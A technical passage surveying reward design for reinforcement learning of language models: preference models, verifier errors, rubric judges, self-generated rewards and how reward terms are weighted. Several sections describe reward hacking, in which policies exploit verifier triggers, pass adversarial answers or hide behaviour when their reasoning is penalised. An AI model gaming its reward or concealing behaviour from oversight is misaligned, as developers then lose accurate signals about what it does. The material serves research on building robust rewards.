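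The essay also raises the problem of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model, which gives each text its own score, can represent preferences only if they contain no cycles, and that three labellers are enough to create one. Suppose they rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Each labeller is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one. Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not help to separate the labellers, because identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

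Comparisons made by language models are inconsistent too. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, and it usually picked A over B and B over C, it would pick A over C at least as often as it made each of those choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule for every combination of model and dataset tested. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models that can represent cycles because they score pairs instead of single texts. A policy gradient still needs one number per rollout, so the pairwise scores have to be converted into something like a win rate.

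These results support part of Gwern's doubt, since the data may not contain a coherent ranking for the network to learn. They do not test whether reward models memorise pairs.

Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Developers often train them by rewarding verdicts that match the rater's. There are only two possible verdicts, so a poor critique can easily lead to the right one, and training then reinforces it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a second network to list the points that a sound critique should cover and to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of points in these groups, the critique's quality is

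$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique with three matched points, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 0.67. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a multiple of $q$, while a wrong verdict in the right format earns 0 whatever the critique contains. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons came with human critiques, but the resulting reward models beat those trained on verdicts alone across seven benchmarks.

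Learned reward models suit qualities that people can recognise but cannot define, provided that developers keep collecting comparisons on the policy's current output. As that output drifts from the texts that raters compared, the reward model's scores become less reliable, and optimising for them too long makes the text worse.

### Verifiers

A verifier checks a rollout against a fixed standard: a reference answer, a set of unit tests or the rules of a formal proof system. DeepSeek-R1's reward has an accuracy part and a format part. Once every rollout in a group follows the format, they all get the same format reward. Subtracting the group average then cancels it, and only the accuracy part still affects the update.

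A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false failure). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly produce false failures, because a correct answer can take many forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5". On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86–93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of the correct answers. Settings also make a large difference. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One of those checkers also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

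When unit tests err, they tend to accept incorrect programs, because they cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong. An automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Having a language model write the tests doesn't easily solve the problem, because 61.9% of model-written tests in the same study were defective and rejected the reference repair.

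Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest of the three, but they check only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement is trivial or mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof earns the reward without solving the problem. An audit of five proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including trivial statements and ones that nobody could prove.

The effect of random errors on learning follows from a short calculation. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong answer passes and $\rho^-$ the probability that a correct one fails. A correct rollout then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

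$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers but failed 10.4% of right ones, so its $J$ was 0.90. A language model acting as verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ was 0.50. Its average reward gap between right and wrong answers was therefore half that of a perfect verifier.

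Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $s(p)$ the standard deviation of the measured reward, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{s(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and noise in the verifier affects only how fast. When $J$ is zero, $p$ has no systematic trend, and when $J$ is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. Rad's team added artificial errors to the tests for Python problems while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model did switch from improving to getting worse where $J$ crossed zero.

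Real training runs end while noise in the reward still affects the result. At a $J$ of 0.3, the model in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, against 20.8 with no added errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found smaller differences. Its peak test reward was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. It was 0.878 with 50% false passes and 5% false failures, and 0.896 with 5% false passes and 50% false failures. Almost all of these figures come from a single random seed, and the paper warns against drawing a general rule about which error is worse. Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when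 30% were reversed.

The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the text. If a feature of the text triggers a false pass, training can make that feature more common. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought too little reward. False failures can also shape the text, as when a policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English answers.

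A verifier is the best choice when the result alone settles whether the work is good. If its errors are mainly correct answers that it rejects, a second check on rejected answers can help while adding little training time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that checked only rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and lengthened each training step by 6%. A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how much it will improve the trained policy. Another checker was far more accurate than the usual software but improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

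### Rubrics applied by model judges

A rubric breaks a judgment of quality into explicit criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish a single overall grade, separate grades for several dimensions, and yes-or-no questions about individual points. The criteria can come from the task's instructions, from mistakes seen in earlier outputs, or from outside standards such as legal rules. A judge, usually another language model, scores each criterion, and the reward is commonly a weighted sum:

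$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that yes-or-no scores are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques hold more information but are hard to turn into a number. Graded levels lie between the two.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with verifiers to train a model that answers questions about images. Several language models propose criteria for each question, and a further step merges them. Every criterion has a description, a weight and a label of "essential" or "additional". If a program can check the criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer and the program compares it with the target. Otherwise a judge model awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The extractor never receives the target, which it might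 copy, and neither model receives the image, because either might work out an answer that the policy never gave.

A weighted sum would let good style compensate for a wrong answer. Yu's team therefore set the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. They also rescale the scores within each group of rollouts so that small differences still affect the ranking. If the scores on a criterion range from 0.91 to 0.99, all above the pass threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1.

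The team compared this reward with ordinary verification of the final answer on three training collections. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. After training, it was 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with rubrics, and 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 without them. Each trained score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably too high for both methods.

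Yu's team also tested the scorer itself on ordinary answers and on 1,000 deliberately bad ones, divided equally among four kinds. All figures are percentages:

| Scorer | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False passes: no final answer | False passes: irrelevant | False passes: plausible but wrong | False passes: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
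| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Targets visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No programmatic check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers differed little across versions, and was highest for the one without a programmatic check. The weaknesses showed up only on adversarial answers. Even the full method passed 18% of these, so "robust" here means improved but still fallible.

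The choice of reward criteria matters as much as how well they are applied. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the reward for long factual answers, keeping the prompts, algorithm and training settings fixed. A grounding score $G$ was 1 if the judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. A coverage score $C$ came from a rubric written for each question, which gave up to 0.8 for required points and, if all of those were present, up to another 0.2 for optional points. An answer with three of four required points scored 0.6, and one with all four and half of the optional points scored 0.9.

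The proxy reward added two general signs of a rich answer to $G$: the number of supported sentences, on a logarithmic scale, and whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. Each had a weight of 0.1. The last reward in the comparison gave this preference a weight of 0.1, coverage 0.4 and grounding 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Context-learning tasks solved | Creative-writing win rate |
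|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and proxy | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |

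Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, partly because the model wrote less and so made fewer claims that could be unsupported. Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of factual sentences and left fewer than one answer in ten fully grounded. The proxy encouraged the model to write more supported sentences but carried no information about which facts the question required, and coverage stayed below its starting level.

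The same conflict was sharper in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding grounding alone raised its share of grounded answers from 0.206 to 0.512 but cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. Weighting grounding and coverage equally kept nearly all of the grounding gain, at 0.499, and raised coverage to 0.457. In early runs that rewarded only grounding, the model's answers shrank within a few steps, so Wang's team had to add a penalty for very short answers.

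Only the three-part reward improved both models on grounding and on the two outside tasks. Model judges scored all of these measures, and a bias toward longer answers could explain part of the gain in creative writing. The loss of coverage under the grounding-only reward is harder to attribute to judge bias, since it appears in both models and follows directly from what the reward leaves out.

A better judge cannot fix a bad rubric. In a medical experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that compared whole answers without the rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Rubrics are most useful when an expert can say what a good answer must contain but no program can check for it, and they need a separate measure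 of quality alongside them.

### The model's own signals

If neither labels nor a judge is available, the reward can come from the policy itself. Majority voting samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. Confidence rewards use the policy's probabilities, for example by favouring texts with high total probability or low entropy.

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and of ten rollouts, three answer 5, two answer 7 and the other five each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 5, so the rollouts that answered 5 are wrongly rewarded and those that answered 7 wrongly get nothing, but the other five correctly get nothing. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. That method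 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later collapse by what they call sharpening. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy for a fixed vote, measured against the current policy, gives that answer the probability

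$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With β equal to 1, a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. Actual updates are smaller but move the probability in the same direction. Because the formula does not depend on which answer is correct, training helps when the policy's most probable answer is right and reinforces the error when it is wrong.

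He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, using majority voting as the reward matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the measured reward continued to rise. Tuning only delayed this, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. In a separate test on 25 individual problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct in only three cases.

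The number of problems matters as well. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference with a model in which each problem has two possible answers. The preference for one of them is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ and all the problems share $v$. The shared part could be a general liking for a certain number or format. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a contribution from every problem. A larger set therefore gives the shared habit more time to grow before the individual answers become fixed. Collapse begins at roughly

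$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random disturbance and $G$ is smaller when the model starts out more confident. For $z_i = \pm 0.5$, which means that each problem's favoured answer has a probability of 0.62, $G$ is 0.51. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 900 problems. Doubling λ reduces it to about 225.

When Ding removed the shared direction in a small Transformer, the collapse disappeared. It returned when Ding put the direction back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs, made from the initial network, were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

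Self-generated rewards are therefore reasonable for short training on a small set of problems that the model already tends to get right. A modest amount of outside checking makes them useful in more cases. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. One model scored an average of 35.40 when a majority answer was accepted only after Lean had verified a proof, compared with 35.56 when the reward used the correct answers.

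### Random rewards as a control

A rising benchmark score does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1, so only 7.7 points of the improvement depended on the reward being correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and even for the Qwen model, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

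A random reward has a $J$ of 0, so the plain policy gradient should have no effect on average. Researchers disagree about what produced the gains. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping, the limit that many algorithms put on the size of each update, strengthens habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in program code. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group found the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family.

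Whoever is right, anyone who claims that a reward works should repeat the training with a random reward and with a reward for format alone, and count only the improvement beyond what those runs achieve. The comparison needs at least two model families and a benchmark newer than the models. Much of the literature does not meet this standard. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

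### Testing a reward before training on it

Most of the failures described above would have been visible in the reward before a full run. The procedure below draws on Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol and Yu and colleagues' audit, with a few additions.

1. Score texts that deserve full marks, including reference answers and correct rewrites of them. This catches simple faults in the software. Gwern's music project used OpenAI's published code, which gave a score of −1 to any sample without a full stop in the expected place. The music notation rarely contains full stops, so every piece scored −1, and training could not work until Gwern found the rule.

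2. Sample rollouts from the policy that is about to be trained, on easy and hard prompts, and have careful people label them without seeing the reward. Calculate the rates of false passes and false failures separately. Ten false passes among 200 wrong answers give a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. If $J$ could plausibly be near zero on some type of prompt, leave that type out or repair the reward.

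3. Try to earn the reward without doing the task. Useful attempts include an empty answer, a single colon, a stock opening such as "Thought process:", an answer cut off before its conclusion, a plausible wrong answer and a long irrelevant one. A trick that works reliably and that the policy could produce is a reason to stop, even if the overall error rate is low.

4. Look at how the scores vary among rollouts for the same prompt. If they are all equal, the prompt provides no training signal. If they mostly follow length, the policy will learn length.

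5. Apply some selection pressure without changing any weights. Use best-of-n sampling with perhaps 64 answers per prompt, and ask people to compare each winner blindly with a randomly chosen answer. If they do not prefer the high-scoring answer, training on the reward is unlikely to help.

6. Run a short pilot beside the random-reward and format-only controls, and track a trusted measure that plays no part in the reward. Then repeat the labelling from step 2 on the new rollouts, because error rates change with the policy. In one of the reviewed studies, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

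## Weighting the reward terms and placing them in the text

A reward that passes these tests may still have several parts, because a developer may want answers that are correct, faithful to their sources, reasonably short and in a set format. The policy gradient needs a single number for each token, so the developer has to decide how to combine the parts and which tokens each part should affect.

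### Adding terms or gating them

The basic choice is between a weighted sum and a gate, which gives no credit at all unless some condition holds. The two can rank the same answers differently, as the grounding score $G$ and coverage score $C$ from the experiments on long factual answers show:

| Answer | $G$ | $C$ | Sum: $0.5G + 0.5C$ | Gate: $G \times C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
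| Short and fully supported | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poor on both counts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the gate, the thorough answer scores no better than the poor one, so training cannot favour it. Before training, about 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers in those experiments were fully grounded. If that rate held for every prompt, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no grounded answer and so provide no training signal. Wang and colleagues report that gated rewards and the reward for grounding alone both led to poor performance on tasks unlike the training tasks, and they recommend adding the reward terms together instead.

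Results from instruction following suggest the opposite. Prompts in this setting contain several requirements, and the reward can be either the share of them that an answer meets or an all-or-nothing score. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the weakness of each. With all-or-nothing scoring, a policy that meets each of ten independent requirements 70% of the time succeeds only 2.8% of the time, so about 80% of groups of eight answers would contain no success. Rewarding the share avoids this, but it gives the same reward to two answers that each meet a different half of the requirements.

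In the paper's experiments, the all-or-nothing reward did at least as well overall. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 70.6% to 76.2% on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, while the share reward lowered it to 68.2% in a run that became unstable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 79.7% with the all-or-nothing reward and 78.6% with the share reward, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly better with the share reward. Before training, these models met every requirement on most IFEval prompts, so they could earn the all-or-nothing reward often enough to learn from it. The starting policy's pass rate is therefore worth checking before choosing an all-or-nothing reward.

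A gate is appropriate when one failure makes the rest of the answer worthless, as with the "essential" criteria in the image-question rubrics. In other cases, the terms can be added together with weights, but overlap can distort the weighting because a quality counts twice if two criteria measure nearly the same thing. Shan and Shao list one method that adjusts the weights for correlations between criteria.

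### Format and length penalties

Format rules often work as gates because a program has to find an answer before it can grade it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a rollout that lacked the closing tag for its reasoning received the same fixed penalty as one that was too short to judge. The software didn't call the judge model for these rollouts, which saved compute.

A large penalty for broken formatting can make GRPO reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains three right answers, four wrong ones and one with a broken format. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1.29 and all the others −0.77. If the broken rollout scores −10 instead, the group's average falls to −0.875. The right answers then have an advantage of +0.54, the wrong ones +0.25 and the broken one −2.62. The update now reinforces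 wrong answers for being well formatted, and this will happen in every group that contains a format error.

The size of a length penalty determines how much extra tokens must improve accuracy to be worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens subtract 0.1, another thousand tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. A developer can set the penalty by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

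Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the effective weight of the length penalty. Suppose that all four rollouts for an easy prompt are correct and have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their rewards differ only because of length, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages would be the same if the penalty's weight were 0.001 instead of 0.1. If two rollouts were correct, two were incorrect and all four had the same length, the advantages would be +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the incorrect ones. Easy prompts can therefore push the policy towards shorter answers as strongly as harder prompts push it towards correct ones.

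When all the rollouts are wrong, a length penalty trains the policy to give shorter wrong answers. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this, as long as it stays below 1 so that a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. Some loss formulas also introduce a length bias. Penalising what the policy writes in its reasoning can train it to hide a behaviour while continuing it.

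### The price of a wrong answer

Many rewards give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $c$ then has an expected reward of $c$, while abstaining always gets 0, so the policy gets more reward on average by guessing whenever $c > 0$, however unsure it is.

With a reward of −3 for a wrong answer, the expected reward of a guess becomes $c - 3(1-c) = 4c - 3$. This is positive only if $c$ is above 0.75. For a general penalty $\lambda$, guessing pays when

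$$c - \lambda(1-c) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

To make the policy answer only above a chosen threshold $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.9 requires 9, and a threshold of 0.99 requires 99.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading without such a penalty is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers optimise for benchmarks that rarely reward it. Of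 ten popular benchmarks that the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompts of existing benchmarks, so that a single model can adapt to each one. (The paper's examples list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) It also stresses that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

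The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much of the hallucination in deployed models it explains, because the argument rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks. Training experiments provide some support. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. On six other datasets, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46, while accuracy barely changed.

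A developer can also reward abstention directly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $a$ for "I don't know", then guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $c$, the probability of being right, is above $a$. Subtracting $a$ from all three rewards and dividing by $1-a$ turns them into 1, $-a/(1-a)$ and 0, so this is equivalent to the penalty scheme with a threshold of $a$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of $a$ reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

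### Making the penalty survive the update

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random threshold in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the trained model ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's normalisation.

In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and these were rare and became rarer during training.

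Without the division, the advantages are ±1 at a threshold of 0.5 and ±5 at 0.9. The policy can now learn the difference, but prompts with high thresholds dominate the gradient. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. Multiplying by a positive number does not change when a guess has a positive expected reward. With $b = 0$ the rewards are the original ones, and with $b = 1$ they are $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so the gap is always 1.

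With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply, while with $b$ fixed at 1 it hardly distinguished them at all. The team raised $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gave the model a strong signal early and smaller updates later.

The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on 30,000 mathematics and knowledge questions. As the accuracy threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was below the required 90%, and the largest shortfalls were on obscure factual questions. When the model had to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, against 58.2% for a model with ordinary training, so learning to abstain reduced its ability only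 slightly.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Another option is to have the policy state a confidence $q$ with each answer and reward it for accuracy about itself. The method of Damani and colleagues, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $c$, the expected reward is

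$$c - c(1-q)^2 - (1-c)q^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $q$ is $2(c - q)$, so it is highest when $q$ equals $c$, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $c^2$, which grows with $c$, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The RLCR model and the correctness-only model were trained on the same questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the correctness-only model, while their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On the six other datasets, the RLCR model's gap was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model, so the improvement carried over only in part.

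RLCR's reward is closely related to the abstention penalty. Imagine offering the policy the abstention game at every threshold and assuming that it answers whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence. Weighting each game by $2(1-t)$ and adding up the rewards gives

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

for right and wrong answers. These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a general version of this link. Other weightings produce other sound rewards, some of which punish overconfidence more than underconfidence.

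The weight on the Brier score is critical. With a weight of $k$, an honest policy expects $c - k\,c(1-c)$. At $k = 2$ this equals $c(2c-1)$, which is negative for any question that the policy has less than an even chance of answering. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better. Tan and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows accuracy in per cent on easy, medium and hard questions from a mathematics dataset and from a reading dataset with some of the source paragraphs removed:

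| Reward | DeepMath: easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA-Modified: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 |
| Brier score, weight 1 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 |
| Brier score, weight 2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 |
| Logarithmic score, weight 1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 |

Doubling one weight destroyed the model's performance in mathematics. On the reading questions, the relative loss was greatest for the hardest ones, as the calculation predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score is also a standard way to reward honest confidence, but its penalties have no limit, so there are even more questions on which giving up brings a higher expected reward than trying to answer.

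The calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether the model will learn it in training. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the Brier score with a weight of 2 did no visible harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A successful run on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that the same weights are safe on another.

### Scores for steps

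All the rewards so far apply to the whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead. It can penalise a mistake where it occurs, but the developer then has to combine the step scores, and the obvious methods have side effects:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps at 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
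| Four steps at 0.8, one at 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Nine steps at 0.8, one at 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so splitting the same work into twice as many steps doubles the reward. A ten-step solution with a serious mistake scores 7.4, well above a sound five-step solution. The policy can keep increasing its reward by adding harmless steps such as restatements and checks. Multiplying the step rewards instead favours short solutions. Their mean does not depend on length if all the steps are equally good, but padding can still dilute the effect of a bad step.

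*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes setting each step's value to the lowest score from that step onwards. Suppose five steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Summing from each step onwards gives 3.7, 2.8, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.9, which mostly reflects how many steps remain. Taking the minimum gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the bad step and those that led to it get a low value, while the sound steps after it keep their high scores. Adding steps also can't raise the value of the solution when the minimum is used.

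However, the minimum depends heavily on the accuracy of the step scorer. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a flawless five-step solution has a 23% chance of having at least one step wrongly scored low, and a flawless ten-step solution has a 40% chance. Training would then favour fewer, longer steps.

### Scores for spans and tokens

Some outputs divide into parts that a program can score separately. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write grading rubrics. The whole rubric earns a reward, mainly for producing an answer that also scores well under other rubrics for the same question. Each criterion then receives a small bonus if it separates good answers from bad ones and a small deduction if it duplicates another criterion. Every token in a criterion gets that criterion's adjusted reward, while the punctuation between criteria gets the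 reward for the whole rubric.

Every token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward over all tokens in the group. The team does not divide this by the standard deviation, because the size of the differences between criteria carries information. The 8-billion-parameter model's rubrics ranked 60.9% of answer pairs the same way as expert rubrics, against 58.0% for GPT-5.2 and 40.0% for the standard Qwen3 model of the same size. Its rubrics were also about twice as long as GPT-5.2's. These scores compare whole systems, so they do not show how much rewarding criteria separately contributed.

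In ordinary prose, the words responsible for a failure are harder to locate. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each requirement. If the instruction is to avoid the word "ride" and the answer contains it, the relevance should be high at that word and near zero elsewhere. A token's reward is its relevance, made positive if the answer meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.

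The method then standardises these rewards within each answer. In a ten-token answer with one offending token, the rewards are −1 once and 0 nine times. Their mean is −0.1 and their standard deviation 0.3, so the offending token gets −3 and each of the others +0.33. The method adds half of each standardised value to the ordinary advantage of the whole answer. If that advantage is −1, the offending token gets −2.5 and the others −0.83. The adjustments within an answer sum to zero, so writing more tokens does not increase the total.

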